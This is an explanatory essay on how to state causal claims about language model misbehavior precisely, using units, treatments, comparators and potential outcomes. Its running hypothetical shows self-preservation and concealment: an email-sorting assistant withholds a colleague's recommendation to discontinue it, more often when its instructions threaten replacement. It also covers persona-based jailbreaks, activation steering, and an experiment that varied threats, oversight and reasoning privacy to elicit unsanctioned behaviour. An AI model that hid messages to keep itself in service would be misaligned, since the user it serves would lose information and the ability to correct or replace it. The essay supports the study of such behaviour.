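# Units, treatments and outcomes in causal claims about language model misbehavior

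## What does it mean to say that a language model caused something?

A language model is a computer program that produces text one word-piece at a time, sampling each piece from probabilities learned from a large body of writing. Companies build these models into assistants that read mail, write code and act on a user's behalf. Some have at times done things nobody wanted, such as hiding information or breaking a rule in their instructions, and people who report such an episode often say that the model caused it. Statisticians and epidemiologists use the potential-outcomes account of causation to give such claims an exact meaning. On this account, a causal claim compares what happened in a case with what would have happened in the same case had one thing been different. Anyone who makes the claim has to name the case, the change, the alternative to the change, and the result.

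Suppose a company gives a manager an assistant that sorts her messages and passes on the ones that need her attention. One morning a colleague writes to recommend that the company discontinue the assistant, and the assistant does not pass the message on. Its instructions that morning included a threat to replace it if its results did not improve. Engineers later run the assistant many times on similar messages. It withholds the recommendation in 10% of runs when the instructions include the threat and in 5% when they do not.

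Whether the model caused the withholding depends on the comparison. If the alternative is having no assistant, the model trivially did, since every message would have gone straight to the manager. If the alternative is the same assistant without the threat, the model is the same in both cases, and only the threat differs. If the alternative is another company's model under the same instructions, nobody knows the answer until somebody tries it. The claim could also be about one morning, every morning on which this manager receives such a message, or every manager who uses the product. These are different questions, none of them the single correct one, and the engineers' 10% and 5% are relevant to only some of them.

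Everyday causal claims have the same gaps. In *Causality*, a textbook chapter on the potential-outcomes framework, Imbens and Rubin start with someone who credits an aspirin with ending a headache. The alternative is clearly not taking the aspirin. The alternative is less clear when someone says that a woman got a good job because she went to college, since she might otherwise have joined the military or an artists' colony, with different effects on her job. Imbens and Rubin say that a causal statement becomes clearer the more exactly the speaker describes the action that would have brought about the alternative. By this standard, saying that a language model misbehaved "because the instructions contained a threat" is nearly as clear as the aspirin claim, while saying that the misbehavior happened "because of the model" is at least as unclear as the college claim.

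### Units, treatments and potential outcomes

The *unit* is the single case in which somebody applies a treatment and records an outcome. In the example, it is one run, in which the assistant sorts one batch of messages. The *treatment* is what somebody changes, or imagines changing, to see what difference it makes. Here it is the presence of the threat. The *comparator* is the alternative, which is the same instructions without the threat. The *outcome* is the recorded result, which can be 1 if the assistant withholds the recommendation and 0 if it passes the recommendation on.

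Every unit then has two *potential outcomes*. Y(1) is the result the unit would show under the treatment, and Y(0) is the result it would show under the comparator. A unit has both, whichever of the two conditions it actually went through. The causal effect on that unit is the difference between them:

Y(1) − Y(0)

For that morning's run, Y(1) = 1, because the threat was present and the assistant withheld the message. Y(0) is unknown. If it is 0, the threat caused the assistant to withhold the message. If it is 1, the assistant would have withheld the message anyway, and the threat had no effect on that run.

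A causal claim includes a comparator as well as a treatment. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, wrote that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. The claim also includes a time. Imbens and Rubin define a unit as an object at a particular moment, and they call it a fundamental mistake to treat the same object at different moments as one unit. An assistant on Monday and the same assistant on Tuesday are therefore different units. Someone may have good reason to assume that the two are alike, but that assumption is not part of the definition of a unit.

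Researchers already use this notation for language models. In *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), the unit is a prompt, the treatment is politeness, and the outcome is the length of the response in tokens (word-pieces). The researchers classified each prompt as polite or not, edited it to reverse its politeness, and sent both versions to OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo at the same time.

### One outcome per unit

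That design comes close to revealing both potential outcomes, but the two versions went through separate calls to the model, and a model that draws its tokens at random can give answers of different lengths even to the same prompt. In general, nobody can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect on that unit. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

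Agricultural researchers had met the problem long before. Splawa-Neyman (1990), usually called Neyman, described a field of equal plots and several crop varieties in *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*, a translation of a 1923 Polish paper. Each variety has an unknown potential yield on each plot, but a plot can grow only one variety. Neyman pictured an urn for each variety, holding one ball per plot with the yield written on it. Drawing a plot's ball from one urn removes that plot's balls from all the others. He showed that the difference between the average yields drawn for two varieties still estimates the difference between those varieties over the whole field. Holland credits the statistician Donald Rubin with first applying these ideas to the study of causation, in 1974. Rubin traces the label "Rubin Causal Model" to Holland's paper.

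One way around the problem is to assume that units are alike. Holland's example is a light switch. A person who flicks it and sees the light come on feels sure that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, but would be less sure if the light had been going on and off by itself all evening. An assistant that draws its tokens at random resembles the unreliable light, because it may pass on the recommendation in one run and withhold it in the next, even with the same batch of messages. Running it again without the threat therefore gives some evidence about Y(0) for that morning, but it is not an observation of Y(0).

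The other way is to give up on the single unit and ask about a group. The *average effect* is the mean difference between the potential outcomes over a stated group of units. Writing E for the average over the group,

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

The right-hand side is what makes progress possible, because some units can supply information about E[Y(1)] and other units about E[Y(0)].

It matters which units supply the outcomes with the treatment and which supply the outcomes without it. Suppose the engineers had run no experiment and had only looked through the records of ordinary use. The managers who write threats into the instructions may be the ones already unhappy with the assistant, and their colleagues may send blunter recommendations to get rid of it. If the assistant tends to withhold blunt messages, it will withhold more often in the runs with a threat even if the threat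 has no effect. Holland called the raw difference between the two groups the *prima facie* causal effect, and in general it does not equal the average effect.

Random assignment makes the two equal on average. For each run, the engineers use a random number to decide whether to include the threat. The number is unrelated to how blunt the message is or to anything else about the run, including things nobody recorded. The runs with and without the threat therefore contain the same mix of cases, apart from chance differences, so the engineers can use each group to estimate what the other would have done with the threat added or removed.

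Suppose the engineers do this with 2,000 runs, 1,000 with the threat and 1,000 without it. The assistant withholds the recommendation in 100 of the runs with the threat and in 50 of the runs without it.

- The average effect is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.
- The risk ratio, one proportion divided by the other, is 0.10 / 0.05 = 2.

With samples of this size, the 95% interval around the 5-point effect runs from roughly 2.7 to 7.3 points. The effect is also specific to the messages the engineers tried, and another set could give different figures.

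Both the ratio and the difference are worth reporting, because the ratio measures how many times as often something happens and the difference measures how many cases are added. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) describes a treatment that raises a risk from 1 in a million to 3 in a million. The ratio is 3, which sounds alarming, but the difference is 0.000002. In the threat example, a difference of 5 percentage points means one additional withheld message for every 20 runs with the threat, or 50,000 in a million. The ratio of 2 alone would not distinguish this from one additional message in a million runs.

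### From the average back to one run

None of this settles what effect the threat had on the morning the message went missing. A run is one of four kinds, depending on its two potential outcomes. Epidemiologists call the corresponding kinds of patient doomed, causal, preventive and immune (Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell, 2012, *Extending the sufficient component cause model*). The table shows two invented mixtures of 1,000 runs.

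| Kind of run | Y(1), with threat | Y(0), without threat | Mixture A | Mixture B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds either way ("doomed") | 1 | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| Withholds only with the threat ("causal") | 1 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Withholds only without the threat ("preventive") | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| Passes the message on either way ("immune") | 0 | 0 | 900 | 850 |

Both mixtures give 100 withheld messages with the threat and 50 without it. In mixture A, half of the messages withheld under the threat would have been withheld anyway. In mixture B, the threat causes all 100 to be withheld and prevents 50 others from being withheld. More runs of the same experiment would not help the engineers choose between A and B, because each run reveals either Y(1) or Y(0), never both.

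The average effect can even be zero when a treatment changes what happens to individuals. A table in *Causal Inference* shows whether each of twenty members of Zeus's family would die with and without an imaginary heart transplant. Ten would die if all twenty had the operation and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero. Yet the operation would kill six who would otherwise live and save six who would otherwise die. Holland pointed out that the average may be irrelevant to someone who cares about one particular unit, however carefully researchers have estimated it. A manager who wants to know why she missed that message is in this position. A company deciding whether to allow threats in the instructions needs an average effect, and 5 points is close to the one it needs.

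The notation has so far relied on what statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption. *Hard, harder, hardest*, a paper on clinical trials, divides it into two parts:

- Consistency: the outcome that researchers observe under a treatment equals the potential outcome written for that treatment.
- No interference: one unit's treatment does not affect another unit's outcome.

Consistency can fail when one label covers several versions of a treatment, such as a mild threat and a severe one. Interference would occur if the assistant kept notes during a run with the threat and read them in a later run without it.

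### The parts that somebody can change

The threat is one sentence in one part of a larger system, and the engineers could have changed other parts instead.

| Part | What it is | A comparison the engineers could make |
|---|---|---|
| Training procedure | The recipe of data, rewards (scores for good and bad outputs) and settings that produces the weights | The same recipe with and without office mail in the data |
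| Weights | The learned numbers that fix the model's output probabilities for every input | This month's weights against last month's |
| System prompt | The standing instructions that the company places ahead of each conversation | With and without the threat |
| User prompt | What the user asks for | "Show me what is urgent" against "show me everything about software" |
| Tools | Functions that the model can call, such as searching a mailbox or archiving a message | With and without the archive function |
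| Sampling | The random draw of each token; a number called the sampling seed starts the draws | One seed against another |

The training procedure is easy to confuse with the weights it produces. Each execution of the procedure, called a training run, produces one set of weights, and another execution with different random choices would produce a different set. The weights then stay the same while the assistant sorts thousands of batches of messages, as they did in all 2,000 of the engineers' runs. That experiment therefore compares two system prompts for one set of weights, and it provides no evidence about whether an assistant with other weights would have withheld fewer messages. The table has no row for the model's persona, the character it presents to users, because nobody can set it directly. Developers create it through the prompt or the training.

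### Developers' decisions as treatments

People who build these systems often change such parts, and they usually want to know what difference a change made. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these decisions fit one scheme. X is the context, such as the user's prompt or the documents the system has retrieved. A is the developer's choice, such as a prompt template or a mixture of training data. Y is the outcome, which might be task success, a safety measure or response time. Y(a) is the outcome that would follow if the developer set A to the option a, and Y(1) and Y(0) are the special case of two options. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiment of its own, but its leading example is practical.

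Some services use a router, a component that sends each query to one of several models to balance quality against cost. The developer has logs of which model answered each query and how well it did. If the router has been sending the harder queries to the larger model, comparing the models' success rates in those logs is misleading. Suppose the larger model answers 70% of hard queries and 95% of easy ones well, and the smaller model 50% and 90%. Out of 1,000 hard and 1,000 easy queries, the router sends 900 hard and 100 easy ones to the larger model and the rest to the smaller. The logs will show a success rate of 72.5% for the larger model and 86% for the smaller, which makes the smaller model look better. In fact, the success rate would have been 82.5% if every query had gone to the larger model and 70% if every query had gone to the smaller one.

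Query difficulty is a confounder here, as bluntness was in the example of the unhappy manager's mail. Random routing would remove the problem. So would comparing the models separately on hard and easy queries, provided that the logs record everything the router responded to. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough for that. They use the word *identifiability* for whether the available data, together with stated assumptions, determine the effect at all. If they do not, collecting more data of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but does not correct its error.

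The same part of a system can also change roles. In the routing problem, the prompt is context and the choice of model is the treatment. Frauen and colleagues also discuss prompt optimization, in which a developer looks for the wording that works best. There, the model can stay fixed and the prompt becomes the treatment. A prompt or a set of weights takes the role of a cause only when somebody asks what would have happened with a different one.

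Their paper also briefly discusses safety audits. When a model produces harmful output, they want to know which aspect of the training caused the failure, such as biased training data or badly specified rewards. Watching the model's behavior may not be enough to tell, because two different reward schemes can lead to identical outputs during training and very different ones in new situations. The engineers with the message-sorting assistant could record another 10,000 runs and measure the effect of the threat very precisely, but they would be no closer to knowing whether the data or the rewards were at fault, because neither varies in those runs.

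## Does "the model" or "its persona" name a definite treatment?

Suppose the company tries two replacements for the assistant and leaves the threat in the instructions. One is another supplier's model, which withholds the recommendation in 10% of runs, the same rate as the present model. The other is a few lines of ordinary software that forward every message from a colleague and so never withhold anything. The present model's average effect on withholding is 0 percentage points compared with the other supplier's model and 10 percentage points compared with the forwarding software.

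Both figures are correct, and they fit together. Write m for the present model, r for the rival and f for the forwarding rule:

E[Y(m)] − E[Y(f)] = (E[Y(m)] − E[Y(r)]) + (E[Y(r)] − E[Y(f)])

0.10 − 0 = 0 + 0.10

The supplier of the present model could truthfully say that choosing it over the rival made no difference to how often recommendations were withheld. That would not show that the model is harmless, since either model withholds one recommendation in ten from its buyer.

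Deleting the threat leaves working instructions, but deleting the model leaves nothing to sort the mail, so somebody has to name a replacement.

| What sorts the mail instead | Recommendations withheld | Effect of the present model | Who needs this comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another supplier's model | 10% | 0 points | A buyer choosing between suppliers |
| A forwarding rule | 0% | +10 points | A company deciding whether to use a language model for this at all |
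| A secretary who overlooks some messages | 12% | −2 points | A manager who could hire one |

No statistical method picks the right row. The choice depends on what the person asking could do or could have done.

Even one row can cover several alternatives. The engineers could give the rival model the current instructions word for word, or rewrite them as its supplier recommends. If the rival withholds 10% of recommendations with the old wording, the same rate as the current model, and 4% with the new, then "the effect of using our model instead of theirs" is either 0 or 6 percentage points.

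### Whether a vague cause can have an effect

Statisticians and epidemiologists have argued for decades about causes that people can bring about in several ways, or cannot bring about at all. Holland reported in 1986 that he and Rubin had once made up the motto "no causation without manipulation". Greiner explains in *Causation and Manipulation* that, even in an observational study, an analyst has to identify an intervention that somebody could hypothetically carry out, even if physical or ethical obstacles mean that nobody ever does.

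Holland illustrated the rule with two explanations of why a student did well on an exam. One is that her teacher coached her, and it is easy to imagine the same student without the coaching. The other is that she is a woman. Holland held that this second explanation means only that women did better than men, because sex is an attribute of the student and she could not have a different one and remain the same unit. He wrote in 2003 that causes are "experiences that units undergo and not attributes that they possess" (quoted in the course notes *4.32 Causes*).

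The threat passes Holland's test easily. Whether the model passes depends on the unit. If the unit is the assistant, the model fails, because it is part of what makes it that assistant, and changing the model would change the unit. If the unit is the batch of messages that reached the manager on one morning, the model passes, because the engineers can have another model sort the same batch.

Obesity is a harder case than sex, because people do gain and lose weight. In *Does obesity shorten life?* (2008), Hernán and Taubman nevertheless objected to studies that estimate its effect on mortality, because these studies compare people by body mass index (weight divided by height squared) without specifying how anyone's index would change. Different ways of reaching the same index may lead to different mortality, even for the same person. Suppose a man could reach an index of 25 through diet or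 through exercise, and would live longer with exercise. Then he has no single potential outcome Y(25), and consistency, the assumption that ties the observed outcome to the potential outcome, fails. In *Does water kill?* (2016), Hernán again presented consistency as one of the conditions for interpreting a number as a causal effect.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl rejected the argument. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, agreed that body mass index is a coarse measure and that a good description of obesity would include many factors. He denied that this makes the effect of those factors undefined. His own account uses structural causal models, in which every variable has a rule that determines its value from the variables directly affecting it. The expression do(X = x) means that X's own rule gives way to the fixed value x while every other rule stays as it was. The probability

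P(death | do(obesity = x))

therefore depends on how the body responds to obesity, and by definition it does not depend on how the person became obese. The effect of reaching x by dieting is a separate quantity, which the same framework can also express. In this framework, consistency is a theorem. Pearl thinks it looks doubtful only to people who confuse a state, such as being obese, with the instrument that someone used to bring it about.

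One of Pearl's analogies is air pressure. Nobody can change the pressure of a gas without changing its volume, its temperature or the amount of gas, and each change has side effects. People still talk sensibly about how tire pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride. Pearl adds that by Hernán and Taubman's criterion, blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on any organ, yet doctors measure and discuss it all the time.

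The tire example works because, as a matter of physics, a tire at a given pressure pushes on the road in the same way whether somebody pumped in more air or the sun warmed it. The effects of obesity may or may not depend on how it came about, and defining do(obesity = x) does not settle whether they do.

### Total cholesterol

Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, gave an example in which the method does matter. Researchers believe that high cholesterol causes heart disease, and they recommend diets that lower it. They do not know that there are two kinds, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Total cholesterol is a combination of the two. The figures are invented:

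| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

In the example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. Heart disease affects 48% of the population and 61% of the people whose total cholesterol is medium. If a treatment brings everyone's total to medium by raising HDL and lowering LDL, 10% will have heart disease. If it does so by lowering HDL and raising LDL, 80% will. Neither result matches the 61% in the records. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous, because setting total cholesterol doesn't determine the levels of HDL and LDL.

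A randomized trial would not reveal the problem, because the researchers would test one drug, get one result, and have no sign that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could produce the opposite result. Spirtes and Scheines say that, without further knowledge, the most informative answer is the whole range of possible effects. Researchers could also assign probabilities to the components or answer "can't tell".

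They then change the figures so that both ways of reaching a medium total give a 30% risk of heart disease. Total cholesterol now has a definite effect on heart disease, even though it still combines two things. It has no definite effect on another illness in the example, because that illness depends only on HDL, striking 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of people with low HDL. So whether a variable has a definite effect can depend on the outcome. Part of the dispute between Pearl and Hernán is therefore the empirical question of whether different ways of bringing about the same state lead to the same result.

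Someone might say of the missing message that "the model's values caused it". Holland would object to calling values a cause if they are attributes of the model. Hernán and Taubman would ask how the values would have come to be different. The developers could have rewarded other conduct in training, or the company could have written other principles into the instructions, and the two might change the withholding by different amounts. Pearl would accept that the sentence has a meaning, provided the speaker has a causal model in which values are a variable that affects withholding, but he would still need reasons to believe that causal model. On Spirtes and Scheines's account, it would matter what "values" combines. An assistant might value both staying in service and sparing the manager unimportant mail. Changes to these could affect the withholding in different directions, and a single score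 for "good values" would hide the difference.

Pearl has a good reason for wanting effects that do not depend on how the cause is changed. Governments can ban cigarette advertising but cannot directly stop people from smoking. Researchers still want to know the effect of smoking itself, because it is more stable across countries than the effect of an advertising ban and helps predict the results of many policies. Pearl argues that if smoking had no effect on cancer, raising cigarette taxes to prevent cancer would be pointless. This is true only if the policy affects cancer through smoking alone. A ban on large sodas could improve health even if obesity were harmless, because sugar may do damage in other ways.

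Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, also resisted a rule that only well-specified interventions count. They considered the restricted potential-outcomes approach useful for particular problems but objected to making it the whole of their field. With language models, though, there is a practical reason to name the intervention. No instrument gives everyone the same reading of a model's values, as a pressure gauge does for pressure, so two engineers who agree that "values" caused the withholding may have different changes in mind.

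### What a study can estimate when a treatment has versions

A treatment with several versions does not make a study useless. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, showed what an ordinary estimate means in that case. Their main example is surgery, where each surgeon who might operate is a version. They write a potential outcome with two entries, Y(a, k), for treatment a in version k. If K(a) is the version that a patient would get under treatment a, the overall effect is

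E[Y(1, K(1))] − E[Y(0, K(0))]

This compares treating everybody with treating nobody, where each treated person gets the version they would ordinarily have received. A researcher can estimate it without knowing who operated on whom. People often need this quantity because a patient may be able to choose surgery but not the surgeon, and a health service cannot have its best surgeon perform every operation.

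The same reasoning applies to "switching to another supplier's model". Suppose there are two other suppliers. One model withholds 2% of recommendations and the other 14%, and the company's purchasing office would give the first to 75% of departments and the second to 25%. The average after the switch is

0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 14% = 5%

which is 5 points below the present 10%. If the purchasing office reversed the shares, the average would be 11%, or 1 point above the present rate. Neither model has changed, yet "switching suppliers" has gone from helping to doing slight harm. As VanderWeele and Hernán put it, a statement that a treatment is better on average always refers to the current policy for assigning versions.

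Analyses of records of ordinary use need an additional adjustment. In the surgery example, a patient's health plan may affect both whether the patient has an operation and which surgeon performs it, but not otherwise affect survival. If surgeons differ in skill, failing to adjust for the health plan can bias the estimate, even though the adjustment would be unnecessary if surgery were one uniform treatment. Randomly assigning the treatment removes this problem.

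In these examples, someone chooses the treatment first and the version follows. With loneliness, the versions come first, because they are the many different events that can make a person lonely. VanderWeele and Hernán divided 229 older adults from Chicago into those who scored above 35 on a loneliness scale from 20 to 80 and those who scored 35 or below. After adjustment for earlier loneliness, earlier depression and other characteristics, the lonelier group later scored 2.44 points higher on a 60-point scale of depressive symptoms, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 4.85.

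If the adjustment was sufficient, this number corresponds to the result of a trial that nobody could run. In one arm, each person would receive a loneliness level drawn at random from the levels above 35 that similar people actually had. In the other arm, the draw would be from the levels at or below 35. VanderWeele and Hernán also point out that an analyst who does not know what the underlying treatment is can hardly tell whether the adjustment covered everything that affects both the treatment and the outcome.

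### Which actions count as changing the cause

Anyone who tests a causal claim has to decide whether an action changed only the supposed cause. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) show in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* how this decision can make a claim impossible to refute.

They begin with a dialogue in which Sofia says that quantity A causes quantity B. She predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, A will vary just as it did before. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, and A now always equals 1. Sofia replies that he has intervened on A as well, and tells him to change B without changing how A varies. He finds an action that does this, and Sofia says her prediction has come true. Her prediction could not have failed, because even if B causes A, Omar could still find some action that sets B to 5 and leaves A varying as before, and Sofia would reject all the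 others as botched interventions.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove a general version of this for causal Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of arrows between variables with a probability rule for each variable. It seems natural to count an action as an intervention on one variable if it changes that variable's rule in the intended way, leaves the other rules alone and creates no new dependencies. Under this definition, no intervention can rule out a network that fits the data from the undisturbed system, even if its arrows point the wrong way.

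They also prove that the difficulty is hard to avoid. They list four requirements that look reasonable for any account of which actions are interventions:

- If an action produces exactly the result that the network gives for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- One action does not count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts does not depend on which other interventions the researcher has in mind.
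- An action that creates dependencies the network does not allow does not count as an intervention.

Only the circular account satisfies all four requirements. To make a network testable, researchers have to give up at least one of them. They might, for instance, accept only actions that cut a variable off completely from its usual causes. The network is then wrong if an action produces a result that no such clean intervention could produce. Philosophers raised a related worry about manipulation theories of causation long ago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes two standard complaints, that these theories are circular and that they tie causation too closely to what humans can do.

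Engineers could easily repeat Sofia's mistake with the message-sorting assistant. Suppose they believe that a self-protective character causes the withholding. They rewrite the instructions to give the assistant a more selfless character, and it still withholds 10% of recommendations. They could say that the new instructions must have changed something else. That might be true, but if they say it after every result like this, no experiment can count against their belief. They can avoid this by writing down, before the experiment, which changes to the assistant will count as changing its character.

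The engineers also have to decide that "self-protective character" is a variable. Some researchers who study the inner workings of language models regard this choice as a subjective step that comes before any causal analysis, since the mathematics starts from a list of variables. Even if an algorithm finds the variables by looking for patterns in the data, people still have to choose the data and the kind of pattern to look for, then decide whether a pattern deserves the name "self-protective". A written definition helps, especially if several people use it to label the same transcripts and the engineers publish how often the labelers agree.

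Evidence can still show that a subjective choice works badly. Total cholesterol was a reasonable choice until researchers compared diets that changed it in different ways and got conflicting results.

### Persona as a cause

A model's persona includes its tone, stated values and conduct. Unlike a person's sex, it is something developers change routinely, and they have at least three ways to do so:

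- Instruction: the company describes a character in the system prompt.
- Fine-tuning: the developer trains the existing weights further, on examples of the character.
- Steering: an engineer alters the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text.

These methods change different parts of the system. An instruction adds text to the prompt, and a later message may conflict with it. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can also affect how the model handles tasks unrelated to its character. Steering changes the computation as the model runs, without changing the prompt or the weights. An assistant might sound equally selfless under each method but withhold a different number of messages.

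The methods may also differ in how long the change lasts. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the example of starting breastfeeding. Some mothers continue for three months and others stop much sooner, so "starting breastfeeding" is not a single treatment and does not determine the infant's weight at three months. Similarly, the persona in which a model starts a conversation may not determine its persona an hour later.

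*The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports evidence of such changes. It compares each model's activations across many personas and identifies the main direction in which they vary. Position along this direction measures how far the current persona is from the trained default, the helpful assistant. The models stayed near the default during bounded tasks such as coding and how-to questions, but drifted away from it when users made emotional disclosures or pressed them to reflect on their own processes.

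The researchers also steered a model along the axis, which changed how readily it fully took on other roles. With that changed the success rate of persona-based jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safeguards by giving it a character to play. In another intervention, activation capping, they kept activations within a normal range along the axis, adjusting them only when they would otherwise have left it. This reduced the rate of harmful or bizarre responses without making the models less capable.

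The capping result is good evidence that the activations along this axis affect conduct, because the researchers changed them and the conduct changed. Calling it an effect of persona takes a further step. A model's activations at a given point are a long list of numbers, h. The axis is a list of the same length, v. The position on the axis is a weighted sum, called a projection:

p = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ

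Very different activations can have the same p, just as different combinations of HDL and LDL can give the same total cholesterol. Suppose the activations consist of only two numbers and v = (0.6, 0.8). The activations (5, 0) have p = 3. Steering by one step adds v and gives (5.6, 0.8), with p = 4. A new system prompt might instead produce (0, 5), which also has p = 4. The prompt and the steering move the model to the same place on the axis, but the resulting activations are far apart, and what the model writes next may differ too.

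Steering along a known direction comes fairly close to Pearl's ideal intervention. At the point where the engineer applies it, steering changes the activation's position along that direction and nothing orthogonal to it, and the rest of the computation responds as it normally would. Steering therefore measures the effect of position along that direction. Researchers must again choose a variable, by deciding whether "persona" means this position or everything that distinguishes one character from another.

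Persona might also be a step between training and conduct: training produces a character, and the character leads the assistant to withhold the message. Capping gives evidence about the second link, from character to conduct, because it changes the activations and leaves the weights fixed. Suppose the engineers hold the assistant near its default persona and the withholding falls from 10% to 7%. Drift away from the default would then account for 3 percentage points under the present weights. The remaining 7% would occur without drift, perhaps because the training data included many examples of assistants that filtered out complaints and the model learned the habit directly.

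Because the definition of a persona includes conduct, "persona" may only rename the conduct it is meant to explain. If the only sign of a self-protective persona is that the assistant withholds messages recommending its removal, then "it withheld the message because it has a self-protective persona" means only that it withheld the message because it tends to withhold such messages. The persona is then present in exactly the runs in which the message is withheld, so no experiment could separate the two.

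To avoid this, the engineers need a measure of the persona that doesn't include the outcome. They could ask the assistant twenty questions about being replaced, before any mail arrives, and score its answers. Suppose high-scoring versions of the assistant withhold 18% of recommendations and low-scoring versions withhold 2%. The score would then be a useful warning, but it might not be a cause, since the same training examples could have produced both the answers and the withholding. Like the analyst with the loneliness scores, the engineers would have a sensible measure but would not know what causes a high score.

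### The comparison with race and sex

The argument over whether sex and race can be causes raises many of the same points. Pearl counts sex as a cause because other things, such as hormone levels and height, respond to it. He reports that Hernán would not grant causal effects to states such as being obese or being black. In *Causation without Manipulation* (2015), a blog post, Pearl compares two sentences about a woman named Mary. Most people accept that Mary would not have become pregnant had she been a man, although they don't know what else would have been different. They are less comfortable saying that her salary would have been higher. Her education and self-esteem might also have been different, and those affect salary. Pearl answers that a complete causal model specifies how these factors would change, so the salary sentence has a definite meaning within the model. He accepts that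 "how do we know?" is a fair question while somebody is still building the model.

Claims about personas divide in the same way. "With a terse persona, the assistant would have written shorter summaries" is like the sentence about pregnancy, because its truth hardly depends on what else would have changed. "With a selfless persona, it would have passed on the message" is like the sentence about salary, because its truth depends on what else the engineers would have changed to make the assistant selfless, and nobody has a complete causal model of a language model's character to consult.

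Researchers who study discrimination often avoid the difficulty by changing a signal of race. They send employers identical job applications under names that suggest different races and compare the replies. The treatment is then definitely the name on the page, and the unit is an employer reading an application. Critics reply that race cannot be detached and varied on its own. A name can also suggest a neighborhood, a school or a social class, and if race consists partly of such associations, holding them all constant would remove part of what the study is about. The same objection applies to a persona, because an experimenter who removed its tone, stated values and conduct would have no persona left to vary.

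The comparison has a limit. Nobody can give a person a different race or sex and let the same life run again, while engineers can send the same batch of messages through the assistant as often as they like, with its persona altered in a different way each time. They can therefore investigate whether persona behaves more like tire pressure or more like total cholesterol. Suppose they use each method to bring the assistant to the same score on their twenty questions, starting from 10% withheld. Two invented sets of results show what they might find:

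| How the engineers change the persona | Withheld, results A | Withheld, results B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 3% | 8% |
| Fine-tuning | 3% | 1% |
| Steering | 3% | 5% |

With results A, the engineers could reasonably speak of the effect of the persona on withholding, at least for these methods and messages. With results B, a more selfless persona lowers withholding by 2, 9 or 5 points depending on the method. A team that had tried only the instruction would have reported 2 points, without any sign that the other methods would produce different effects.

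## What can be learned by changing the prompt or the situation?

The engineers could test the threat easily because it is text. They can add or delete a sentence without retraining the model, so the weights are the same in every run, and they can randomly assign a version of the instructions to each run. Most of the assistant's situation is just as easy to change, because the messages in the inbox, the manager's calendar and the company's announcements also reach the model as text.

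The engineers can also repeat a run as often as they like. Call one batch of messages, with everything else the model reads apart from the text under test, a scenario s. Nobody can observe both potential outcomes of a run, but for fixed weights w each scenario has a probability of withholding with the threat and another without it. The engineers can estimate both by running the same scenario many times each way. Their estimand, the exact quantity they want to learn, is the mean difference over a stated set of scenarios S:

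Effect = average over s in S of [P(withheld | threat, s, w) − P(withheld | no threat, s, w)]

Both w and S are part of the definition, so the 5 points in the running example need not hold for another model or another office.

### Changing several things in one experiment

Suppose the engineers also want to know whether it helps to tell the assistant to consult the manager when it is unsure. In a *factorial design*, they include or leave out the threat and the consulting sentence in every combination, with 500 runs for each of the four. Without the consulting sentence, the assistant withholds the recommendation in 10% of runs with the threat and 5% without it. With the consulting sentence, it withholds the recommendation in 4% of runs, with or without the threat.

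Every run counts toward both comparisons, so the engineers can test two sentences with the 2,000 runs they would have needed to test one. They also learn that the threat adds 5 points without the consulting sentence and nothing with it. Statisticians call this an interaction. The average effect of the threat is 2.5 points if half the runs include the consulting sentence, but 0.5 points if 90% do. An average effect from a factorial experiment therefore depends on how often the other factors take each value.

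*Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) kept the model and a set of questions fixed and varied five factors in the prompt. One was in the system prompt, and the other four were manipulative features of the user's wording, such as personal insults and approval that depends on the answer. Each factor was either present or absent, which made 32 combinations, few enough to run them all.

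### The UK AI Security Institute's experiment

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute used the same approach on a much larger scale. They varied 12 factors across 11 simulated workplaces and 23 language models, from Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and collected 628,653 samples. The outcome was "unsanctioned behaviour", which they defined separately for each workplace as a particular act that violates norms or human intentions.

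| Factor | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|
| *Strategic* | |
| Goal instruction | Whether the system prompt gives the AI a goal |
| Goal conflict | Whether the people in the scenario have a different goal from the AI |
| Threat | Replacement, a milder or indirect threat, or none |
| Oversight | Whether a person will apparently review the AI's actions |
| Efficacy | Whether the unsanctioned act would achieve anything |
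| Reasoning privacy | Eight conditions on whether people can read the AI's reasoning |
| *Non-strategic* | |
| Anti-misalignment instruction | From encouraging creativity to forbidding deception and sabotage |
| Independence instruction | From "act on your own" to "defer to humans" |
| Reasoning instruction | How to think the task through |
| Filler | How much irrelevant material surrounds the task |
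| Date | Eight dates from July 2024 to April 2026 |
| Reasoning tag | Eight labels for the section where the AI writes its reasoning |

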